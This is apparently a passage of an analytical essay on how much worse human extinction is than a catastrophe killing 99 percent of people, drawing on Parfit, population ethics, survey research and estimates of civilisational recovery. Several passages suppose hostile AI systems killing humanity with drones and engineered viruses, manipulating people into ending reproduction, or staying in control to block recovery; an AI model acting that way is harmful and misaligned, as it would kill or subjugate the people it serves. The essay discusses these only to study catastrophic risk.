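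That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. If each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and the total is discounted by 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the programme costs. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, but living Americans would still break even if the reduction were about 0.08 points. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

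Shulman and Thornley prefer an argument that counts only people now alive to one based on the far future, partly because the far-future argument would justify too much spending. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) gives an example in which pricing all present and future lives at $50,000 each would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on preventing a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times the size of the world economy. By contrast, the economist Jason Matheny calculated in 2007 that ordinary values of life would warrant $16 billion to $32 billion a year, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. Voters might accept the smaller sum, but Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could impose the sacrifices needed for spending on the larger scale.

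Shulman and Thornley argue that for most safety measures, it makes little practical difference whether the case rests on present lives or on humanity's future, because whatever protects people now alive also protects that future. Refuges designed to help civilisation recover are an exception. A refuge that kept 10,000 people alive when everyone else died could turn extinction into a recoverable catastrophe, but if only present lives are counted, its benefit is 10,000 people saved out of 8 billion. They think governments should build refuges only to the extent that living citizens want to pay for them.

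### Counting years instead of deaths

If life-years are the measure, the cost of extinction depends on how long people would otherwise have lived. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how much this can matter. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people who already exist and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might develop medicine that kept everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

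(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Keeping the 1,400 years but discounting future years at 3 percent annually gives a break-even risk of about 44 percent. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. In his more detailed models, developers can make AI safer by waiting, and the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

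Jones and Bostrom both set future generations aside, yet Jones recommends large sacrifices for safety and Bostrom accepts large risks, mainly because they ask different questions. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer, while Bostrom compares its dangers with the 170,000 deaths a day that continue without it. A severity scale that sets "no catastrophe" at zero leaves those deaths out, so a regulator who limits the tail average still has to count the harm from delay separately.

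If people now alive would otherwise live 40 more years each, they lose 320 billion life-years in an extinction. If they would live 1,400 more years each, they lose 11.2 trillion. The loss from near-extinction rises by the same factor if the survivors still get their long lives, so the severity ratio stays the same. If the survivors instead lose the new medicine and live only 40 more years, near-extinction destroys an average of 1,399.6 of the 1,400 years each person could have had, and the ratio falls to 1.0003. Any other harm to the survivors also makes near-extinction closer in severity to extinction. As long as the survivors are a typical cross-section of humanity, adding up present people's losses can't produce a ratio above 1.01.

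### Giving extra weight to large death tolls

Perhaps an accident's score should grow faster than its death toll. Many people regard one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Risk analysts often represent this by scoring an accident with *N* deaths as *N* to the power *a*. An exponent of 1 counts every death equally, and a higher exponent gives extra weight to large accidents. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter for engineers, describes safety limits that use exponents of 1 and 2. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely to meet the limit.

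The evidence for any such exponent is weak. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) reviewed several empirical studies and concluded that no function of the number of deaths adequately captures an accident's effect on society. This is partly because accidents also warn of future trouble, so a small accident that reveals an unknown danger can matter more than a large, familiar one. This effect could hardly make extinction worse, since nobody would be left to act on the warning.

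In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) examined research on whether people are catastrophe averse, meaning that they would prefer one certain death to a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths, although the expected number of deaths is the same. They found more evidence against this preference than for it. An exponent below 1, which would fit the opposite preference, lowers the severity ratio below 1.01.

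Suppose, though, that large death tolls do deserve extra weight. Extinction kills 1/0.99 times as many people as near-extinction, so the severity ratio is (1/0.99) to the power *a*. To reach a chosen ratio *R*, the exponent has to be

*a* = ln *R* / ln(1/0.99),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 2 requires an exponent of about 69, and a ratio of 5, where the choice between policies A and B turns, requires about 160. The table compares these with the exponents in safety standards.

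| Exponent | Extinction compared with 99 percent mortality | 99 percent mortality compared with 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times as bad | 1.1 times as bad |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 69 | 2.0 | About 720 |
| 160 | 5.0 | About 4.2 million |

Exponents of 69 and 160 are absurd even for someone who feels strongly about large accidents. At 69, an accident that killed two people would be about 590 quintillion times as bad as one that killed one. Such exponents also put the largest jump in the wrong place. Anyone who singles out extinction thinks the last 1 percent of deaths matters most, but an exponent high enough to make extinction twice as bad as 99 percent mortality makes 99 percent mortality hundreds of times as bad as 90 percent, although both leave survivors.

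Some people will accept a ratio close to 1. Parson, for instance, would set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the destruction of advanced civilisation, not at "the extermination of the remaining hungry bands."

A much higher severity ratio needs a reason other than the death toll. One of Jones's alternative cases provides one by counting a single future generation, as large as the present population, and valuing each of its lives at twice what an average adult now has left. Extinction is then three times as bad as the loss of present lives alone, and the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. If the survivors of near-extinction eventually produced that generation in full, only extinction would destroy it, and the severity ratio would be about 3. With two such generations, it would be about 5.

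## Is extinction far worse than 99 percent mortality?

The best-known argument for a severity ratio well above 1.01 comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and 99 percent mortality or between 99 and 100 percent. He expected most people to choose the first, which accounts for almost all the deaths, but he thought the second was "very much greater."

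His reason was that extinction would cut off so much possible history. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were compressed into one day, 5,000 years of civilisation would last less than half a second. Survivors of the smaller war might rebuild and live through the remaining time, but the larger war would leave no survivors.

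Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him that extinction is far worse than 99 percent mortality. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would object to the happiness lost. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would object that extinction prevents the greatest achievements, which are still to come. Parfit gave the example of non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

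### From a comparison to a ratio

As before, near-extinction scores 1 and extinction scores *R*, so the step from peace to near-extinction is 1 and the step from near-extinction to extinction is *R* − 1. The claim that the second step is greater implies only that *R* is above 2. Parfit's phrase "very much greater" suggests a higher number but doesn't specify one. It fits a second step ten times the first, which gives a severity ratio of 11, and also one a million times the first, which gives a ratio of 1,000,001.

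Policy A from the first section, which risks extinction, is worse than policy B, which risks near-extinction, only if extinction is more than about five times as bad as near-extinction. People who disagree with Parfit think it is less than twice as bad, so they should all regard B as worse. Agreeing with him doesn't settle the choice, because someone who agrees could think extinction is three times as bad, which makes B worse, or ten times as bad, which makes A worse.

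We can also ask how much the lost future has to matter for Parfit to be right. Suppose that the survivors of near-extinction recover fully, so that only extinction destroys the future. Let *f* be the value of that future, measured against the loss of everyone now alive. Then

*R* = (1 + *f*) / 0.99,

which exceeds 2 when *f* is above 0.98. So the last step is larger if humanity's whole future matters about as much as the lives of the people alive today. Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight will clear that bar easily. A ratio of five requires a future worth about four times as much as all present lives, and a ratio of a million requires one worth about a million times as much. An intuition about which step is larger can't supply such figures. They have to come from a view about why the future matters, together with an estimate of how much of it there would be.

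### Counting the missing lives

Many people think that deaths are only part of what makes extinction terrible. Mogensen (2023) explains this view in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* by pointing out that billions of people will also die if humanity continues, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will survive them.

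On the total view, that difference is important because the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. A good life three centuries from now adds as much as an equally good life today, and extinction prevents all such future lives. If the future is long and most lives in it are good, the missing lives easily outnumber the present ones, and the severity ratio grows in proportion.

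Person-affecting views reject the first step of this argument. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that happiness is good because it is good for people, so morality should be concerned with making people happy, not with making happy people. The total view, by contrast, can seem to treat people as containers for welfare. In a recorded talk, Parfit said that such principles imply that if everyone chose to have no children and human history ended, this would be neither worse nor wrong. He called the principles "deeply mistaken" but conceded that they are not obviously false.

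His main objection concerns policies that change who will exist. Suppose a government uses up natural resources instead of conserving them. Its decision affects whom people meet and when they have children, so the people alive in the distant future are not those who would have lived under conservation. Their lives are worse than those other lives would have been, but still worth living, and they would never have existed without the policy. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing is wrong with it, although most people think it is wrong to leave a worse world to later generations.

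Parfit also found a contradiction in one version of the view. In one outcome, Jack has a life worse than nothing and Jill never exists, and in another, Jill has such a life and Jack never exists. Each outcome is bad for the person in it and good for nobody, so this version ranks each as worse than the other.

These objections are serious, but they do not establish the total view. The resources example compares two groups of future people, one better off than the other. A principle could rank the better-off group higher without implying that more people would be better still. The total view also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and refused to accept it. He looked for a theory that avoided both problems, which he called Theory X, and admitted that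 he had not found it. He believed that extinction would be far worse than near-extinction more confidently than he believed any theory that might explain why.

Even on the total view, the answer depends on how good future lives would be. If most were miserable, their absence would count as a gain. According to Mogensen, Parfit returned to the subject in 2011 and leaned towards thinking that the good in humanity's future would outweigh the bad, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

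The future lives at stake do not have to be human either. Mogensen imagines a future without human bodies but with billions of minds running on computers, copied long before from human brains, and asks whether they would still be people in a meaningful sense. A total view that includes all beings with welfare would count good digital lives whatever we called them. It could rate extinction caused by AI as less bad than extinction caused by a pandemic, if the AI systems that replaced us had good lives. If those systems felt nothing, both extinctions would cause the same loss of future welfare.

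### Unfinished work and humanity's own worth

Some philosophers think extinction would be very bad even though they don't believe that extra happy lives improve the world. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops a suggestion that Jonathan Bennett made in 1978. Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but he thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes long, unfinished projects.

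Knutzen's main example is science. Within a few centuries, people went from discovering cells to decoding the human genome, and there is no sign that they have run out of things to learn. Not every worthy goal is a reason for humanity to continue. Ending hunger may be more urgent than exploring space, but it gives us a reason to feed the people who exist rather than to have more of them. Finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue.

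Samuel Scheffler puts more weight on what people already value. People who value friendship, music or a tradition generally want it to last, and extinction would end all of these together. He also argues that people now alive depend on the expectation that others will follow them, so much of what they do would lose its point if they learned that humanity would soon end. Susan Wolf replied that people could still find value in their present lives. Even if Scheffler is right, this second harm requires advance warning, so a sudden extinction would not cause it.

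The two accounts also differ on how much survivors could preserve. If most languages and traditions died with 99 percent of the population, near-extinction would already destroy much of what Scheffler wants to preserve. But near-extinction would only delay science, as long as the survivors eventually resumed it. The severity ratio of extinction to near-extinction should therefore be higher on the account that values unfinished work.

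*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts the case for maximising the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has value for its own sake. Fanciullo explains the second idea by comparing humanity with wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. Someone who properly appreciates such a thing wants it to survive. This fits Parfit's comparison, since humanity would continue to exist as long as a few people survived.

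The answer depends on what humanity is. The paper *‘Humanity’* argues that most people, when pressed, do not use the word simply for all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members. Frick leaves open what humanity's survival would require.

On views like these, a person can reject the total view and still score extinction above its death toll, but the ratio exceeds 2 only if unfinished science or humanity's own worth matters about as much as the lives of eight billion people. Someone could deeply regret the end of science and still think it mattered a tenth as much, which would give a ratio of only 1.11. None of these accounts gives a rate for converting the loss it describes into deaths.

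### Could the deaths be all that matters?

According to equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it causes, because afterwards nobody is left for things to be bad for. Someone who holds such a view can still think that extinction by violence would be the worst event in history and that governments should do a great deal to prevent it. The death of eight billion people is already too large for anyone to imagine, and it can seem backwards to treat it as minor compared with the loss of hypothetical people.

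A superintelligent AI might kill everyone with drones and engineered viruses. This is bad on both equivalence views and the total view, though for different reasons. The views disagree about a second case, in which the AI uses honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the last people die of old age about 120 years later. If nobody is coerced and nobody suffers, equivalence views imply that nothing about the outcome is bad, while the total view implies almost the same loss as in the first case.

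A severity score measures how bad an outcome is, not whether anyone acted wrongly. Many people find the equivalence verdict on voluntary extinction plausible because having no children wrongs nobody. But someone can believe that each couple's choice is blameless and still think the end of humanity would be a great loss.

Equivalence views can put the severity ratio a little above 1.01. People in ordinary disasters can take comfort in the survival of their families, their country or the world. People who knew that nobody would survive might suffer a despair that a near-extinction would not cause. To raise the ratio to 2, though, this extra despair would have to be as bad as about 7.8 billion deaths, and in a quick catastrophe there would be hardly any time for it.

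A few philosophers go further and say a world without humans would be better. Mogensen discusses David Benatar, who thinks human lives contain so much suffering that they are not worth starting. Others are more concerned about animals. Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our disappearance with a "hearty 'Good riddance!'" Todd May argued in 2018 that people torment so many animals, with so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Some also fear that future people would treat digital minds as badly as they now treat farm animals.

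On such a view, *f* is negative. If the future's overall badness is even slightly more than a hundredth of the value of present lives, extinction scores as less bad than near-extinction, and killing the last survivors would count as an improvement. Most people who think humanity should end would be horrified by such killing, because they want extinction to come about only by choice. A scale that scores outcomes alone can't represent this objection. The argument about animals also depends on our treatment of them not improving much, which is hard to predict confidently over centuries.

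### What people say when asked

Thirty-five years after Parfit guessed how most people would answer him, psychologists at Oxford tested his guess. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and about 78 percent said yes. On average, the respondents also felt strongly that people should prevent it and considered reducing the risk somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care.

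In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst. In the basic version, these were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. The 83 percent who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent mortality or the one between 80 percent mortality and extinction. Only 23 percent of them chose the second, which Schubert and colleagues describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad."

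Four other groups saw altered versions:

- The catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- It left people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- The outcomes were the same as in the basic version, but a note asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.
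- Humanity, if it survived, went on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. After the 80 percent catastrophe, it first recovered to its original size.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They gave the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table includes only participants who gave the expected ranking, and shows what share of them found extinction uniquely bad.

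| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nothing prompts them to consider the future. The differences between versions were statistically clear in both countries, except that the US difference between the sterilisation and basic versions could be due to chance. If we count all the excluded participants as *not* finding extinction uniquely bad, the pattern remains, with British figures of 19, 39 and 67 percent for the basic, reminder and utopian versions.

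The specialists' answers are weaker evidence than their near-unanimity suggests. Only 28 of them gave the expected ranking in the basic version, and Schubert and colleagues recruited them through the effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk. Many had probably met Parfit's argument before. Their answers show that people who work on the problem tend to accept his view, but not whether the view led them to the work or came from it.

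Using 80 percent mortality instead of 99 also makes it easier to find extinction uniquely bad. The first step is then 0.8 and the last step is 0.2 + *f*, so the last step is larger when *f* exceeds 0.6. In Parfit's version, *f* must exceed 0.98. Anyone who chose the first step at 80 percent should also choose it at 99 percent, so the majority result carries over. Some of the minority might switch to the first step at 99 percent, as someone who values the future at 0.8 would.

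The calculation also shows that the majority answer rules out little. Someone could think that losing humanity's future is as bad as four billion deaths and still choose the first step. The question was only which difference is greater, so a participant with a ratio of 3 gave the same answer as one with a ratio of a million.

### Do people overlook the future or discount it?

Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would happen later. The zebra version supports the first claim, since people presumably feel less for zebras, and more of them found extinction uniquely bad in that version. The reminder supports the second claim. Participants could have worked out everything in it for themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely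 to give that answer. In a blog post about the study, Schubert says lay views on the subject may be "relatively unstable," partly because most people have not thought much about it.

Neglect does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans still chose the first difference just after reading a note that extinction would leave humanity with no future. Some of those who changed may have been following a hint, because the note asked them to "please remember" the long-term consequences, with those words in bold.

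Neglecting the future explains the answers of perhaps a quarter of people. This rough estimate treats the groups as alike, although different people saw each version. In Britain, 23 percent found extinction uniquely bad without help, another 27 percent did so once reminded of the future, and another 26 percent did so only when the future was utopian. The remaining 23 percent did not do so even then. In the US, the four shares were 19, 21, 27 and 33 percent. Neglect could explain more of the answers if one short note was not enough to make the future vivid.

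The participants who agreed with Parfit only when told the future would be utopian seem to have thought about the future and cared about it. In the first American survey, people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction was. Someone with average expectations might reasonably think that losing an ordinary future is less bad than billions of deaths, but that losing a wonderful one is worse. The utopian version also asked participants to assume that humanity would recover and flourish, which nobody can guarantee, so those who agreed with Parfit under that assumption might not agree about the real world.

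There is also direct evidence that many people doubt the premise of the total view. Schubert and colleagues asked the first American group whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. People who leaned towards yes were more likely to think extinction bad, but the link was weak.

Later research has mostly examined how bad extinction is and how much priority it deserves. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* covers five studies with 2,147 participants in the US and China. It found that 66 to 70 percent of people thought extinction within a century would be bad, 21 to 27 percent thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good. The similar results in the two countries suggest that these opinions are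 not peculiar to Americans.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a version of the same research, reports that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent. People thought the chance would have to be around 30 percent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. If they scored extinction thousands of times worse than other disasters, a 5 percent chance would probably be more than enough to make it the highest priority, unless they thought little could be done about it. Their views on priority were also hard to change with reasoned arguments. This fits poorly with the idea that people would accept Parfit's view if someone explained what they had missed, although judging priorities is different from comparing three outcomes.

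Other work suggests that people do value humanity's survival, but not in the way the total view recommends. In a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred a long history with few people alive at a time, such as one million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. The researchers take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare of its members, which is close to Frick's position. If so, public opinion might support a severity ratio above 1.01 without supporting one that grows with every additional future life.

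All of this evidence is a limited guide to the public's view. The British participants in the main experiment came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and only 35 percent of them were women. For *The End of the World*, a research project that began in May 2025, ORI plans nationally representative surveys of Americans, along with experiments and interviews.

Schubert and colleagues lowered the death toll to 80 percent so that participants would find recovery plausible. If Parfit's smaller war happened today, it would leave about 80 million people alive, scattered across a ruined world. If they never rebuilt what was lost, near-extinction would destroy most of the future, as extinction would, and the severity ratio would fall back towards 1 however much that future was worth.

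## How should a catastrophe that humanity may recover from be scored?

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, but nobody would know at the time whether they would. They might restore industry within a few centuries, or live as subsistence farmers until some later disaster killed them. The score of a near-extinction therefore has to include the probability that its effects are permanent.

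Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish a catastrophe's immediate severity from its effect on humanity's future. Two disasters with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one destroyed the knowledge and organisation needed for rebuilding. They define *Q* as the probability that humanity, after a catastrophe, avoids extinction, permanent loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and permanent loss of meaningful influence over its own course. The chance of never recovering, *q*, is 1 − *Q*, but they do not estimate it.

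### A ceiling on the severity ratio

Let *d* be the immediate loss from near-extinction, *D* the immediate loss from extinction and *F* the value of the lost future. Near-extinction then scores *d* + *qF* and extinction scores *D* + *F*, so the severity ratio is

*R* = (*D* + *F*) / (*d* + *qF*).

This ratio has a ceiling. Multiplying the top by *q* gives *qD* + *qF*, which is smaller than the bottom whenever *qD* is smaller than *d*. Near-extinction kills 99 percent of people, so *d* is 0.99*D* and the condition holds for any *q* below 0.99. It follows that

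*R* < 1/*q*.

If humanity never recovers from one near-extinction in a hundred, the expected loss from each near-extinction is at least a hundredth of the loss of the future, so extinction can be at most 100 times as bad as a near-extinction. The table shows how quickly this ratio approaches its limit.

| Value of the lost future | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
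| Equal to all present lives | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 times all present lives | 93 | 51 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 times | 910 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 999 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

For policies A and B from the first section, which one is worse depends on whether the ratio is above or below about five. If *q* is above 20 percent, B is worse however much the future is worth, assuming that the ten-million-death disaster does not threaten the future. If *q* is 10 percent, A becomes worse once the future is worth about eight times as much as all present lives. Valuing the future at a trillion times as much as all present lives gives practically the same ratio as valuing it at a million times as much. The ceiling applies only to the ratio, but both scores keep growing with *F*, so a large future can still determine how either one compares with a smaller disaster.

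Recovery may also be partial. A civilisation certain to recover to only 90 percent of what it would have achieved would lose as much on average as one with a 10 percent chance of never recovering. We can therefore read *q* as the expected share of the future that the catastrophe destroys. Delay alone adds little to *q*, because a setback of a thousand years is a millionth of the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable.

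### Would the survivors die out?

Very few people have studied what *q* might be. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez, a researcher who has worked there, may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. She studied whether the survivors of a collapse would soon die out if the catastrophe killed 50, 90 or 99.99 percent of people. She judged extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely" in the 50 percent case, "very unlikely" at 90 percent mortality with a nuclear winter, and "fairly unlikely" at 99.99 percent mortality with damage from both nuclear and biological weapons. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people, far fewer than the 80 million who would survive a 99 percent death toll.

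She first argues that a recovery needs few people. She puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000, and notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, many of whom could feed themselves without modern supply systems. Others could live on leftover food while they learned to farm or fish. She still expects terrible losses after the initial catastrophe. In the nuclear winter case, famine and fighting might reduce 800 million survivors to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions.

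She also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If *n* groups of survivors each have a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, all of them die out with probability *p* to the power *n*. For 80 groups of 10,000 people, a 90 percent chance of each group dying out gives about a 1-in-5,000 chance of extinction. Raising the chance for each group to 99 percent raises the chance of extinction to 45 percent.

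The independence assumption matters more than the other inputs. If a single threat had a 5 percent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 percent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared threats would make her calculations too optimistic. She thinks distance would protect most groups from one another's droughts and epidemics, but that survivors confined to a small area, such as part of Australia, would be much more vulnerable. She calls her work a first step and reports spending only about an hour on whether scattered survivors could find each other.

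There is no close historical precedent for a disaster that kills 99 percent of people everywhere at about the same time. The Black Death killed between 23 and 60 percent of Europeans, and the Second World War killed about 75 million people, roughly 3 percent of the world's population. Many societies have collapsed for good, but people elsewhere carried on. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that past disasters don't show whether humanity would recover from a future one.

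### Would they rebuild?

Survivors of a catastrophe might never regain an advanced civilisation. Rodriguez examined this possibility in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, which considers a fall back to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several regions soon after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly in a suitable climate. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it happened only once. Her best guess is that it would follow farming after about 10,000 years if history ran again. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the average wait might be 90,000 years.

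Survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked, such as books, scrap metal and working examples of machines. The world has 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Rodriguez therefore estimates that recovery would be 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialisation. It would take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess about Britain and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one.

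She then compares these times with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe humanity out. Her percentages match a simple race. If recovery takes *T* years on average, natural extinction takes *N* years on average, and each is equally likely to arrive in any given year, the chance that extinction comes first is

*q* = *T* / (*T* + *N*).

If *T* is 30,000 years and *N* is 870,000, for example, *q* is 3.3 percent. The table gives her estimates for two rates of natural extinction and the ceilings they imply for the severity ratio.

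| Yearly chance of natural extinction | View of British industrialisation | Chance of recovery | Ceiling on severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | Best guess | 99.6–99.99% | 250–10,000 |
| 1 in 870,000 | Very lucky | 97–99.9% | 33–1,000 |
| 1 in 14,000 | Best guess | 81–99% | 5–100 |
| 1 in 14,000 | Very lucky | 32–93% | 1.5–14 |

Rodriguez's main estimate of the odds of recovery is 97 to 99.99 percent, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The higher extinction rate looks too pessimistic for ordinary natural risks, since at that rate humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. But a small population in a damaged world might be more fragile than our ancestors, so the lower rows are worth keeping as a rough allowance for unfamiliar dangers.

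The speed of recovery is also very uncertain. The largest multiplier, between 5 and 10, comes from her assumption that useful institutions and values would survive, which she calls "very speculative". Without it, her other multipliers give a range of about 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding could take longer than industrialisation did the first time. Societies have also lost knowledge before. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and people mostly stopped building with concrete until 1824, even though Roman concrete structures were still standing. Books should make such losses less likely, but they are a poor substitute for skills learned by practice.

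Rodriguez published the draft with a warning that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than when she wrote it, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. A commenter on *Fruit picking as an existential risk* complains that people concerned about existential risk assume, without much argument, that recovery is trivial on long timescales, although several who have studied it think it could be very hard.

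The optimistic researchers also did not work fully independently. Lewis Dartnell supervised the draft, and his book on rebuilding civilisation supplies much of its technical evidence. Rodriguez drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. The philosopher William MacAskill advised on the wider project. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who had worked separately.

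Her percentages also leave out further man-made catastrophes. A rebuilt civilisation would face nuclear weapons and advanced AI again, but a civilisation that never collapsed would face them too. These risks therefore add to *q* only if they are greater after a collapse than they would have been without one, which they could well be. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery or a few, but doubts there are enough for many.

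### When the AI is still running

The evidence on recovery from pandemics and nuclear wars would apply fairly directly if AI contributed to a near-extinction and then played no further part. For example, terrorists might use a model to design a pathogen, and the computers might stop when the power failed. The evidence would apply much less well if AI systems caused the disaster and were still pursuing the goals that led them to cause it.

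Several of the reasons for optimism depend on nobody having advanced technology after the collapse. Rodriguez doubts that one group of survivors could kill all the others, because it would lack the transport and weapons to reach people scattered around the world. In the recovery draft, she doubts that anyone could permanently stop technological progress, because enforcing a global ban would require advanced weapons and surveillance. AI systems that controlled working factories and drones might have the transport, weapons and surveillance that human survivors would lack. They would also threaten every group, so the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent.

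Humanity's chance of recovering depends heavily on whether the AI systems could maintain themselves. Without people to run the grid, some places would lose electricity within 4 to 24 hours, although a very robust plant such as the Hoover Dam might in theory run for several years. An AI that killed most of humanity before it could repair power stations and make chips might not survive long afterwards. If it waited until it could do those things, the survivors would be much worse off.

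Suppose hostile AI systems remain in control and make recovery impossible with probability *h*, and the chance of never recovering is otherwise 1 percent. Then *q* = *h* + 0.01(1 − *h*). If *h* is 10 percent, *q* is 10.9 percent and the severity ratio cannot exceed 9.2. If *h* is 20 percent, *q* is 20.8 percent and the maximum ratio is 4.8, which makes policy B worse than policy A however much the future is worth. Nobody has good evidence for either value of *h*. But a *q* of 1 percent, taken from work on natural threats, would be hard to defend for a catastrophe in which the AI was still active.

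An analyst should therefore give different kinds of near-extinction their own values of *q*. A single average can also mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a policy may reduce the total risk while making the remaining catastrophes less recoverable on average. For example, if a policy prevented only pandemics from which survivors would have recovered, the average *q* of the remaining catastrophes would rise even though nobody would be worse off.

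### Expected loss or final outcome?

The formula *d* + *qF* scores a near-extinction *ex ante*, by its expected loss just after the event, before anyone knows whether the survivors will recover. *Ex post* scoring instead uses the actual outcome, so the score is *d* if humanity recovers and *d* + *F* if it never does.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, draws the same distinction between ex post and ex ante definitions. On the ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On the ex ante definition, it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has only a 1 percent chance of ever falling. It is an existential catastrophe from the start on the ex ante definition, because it removes nearly all the expected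 value. On the ex post definition, it has a 99 percent chance of being one, and if the dictatorship fell, it would never have been one.

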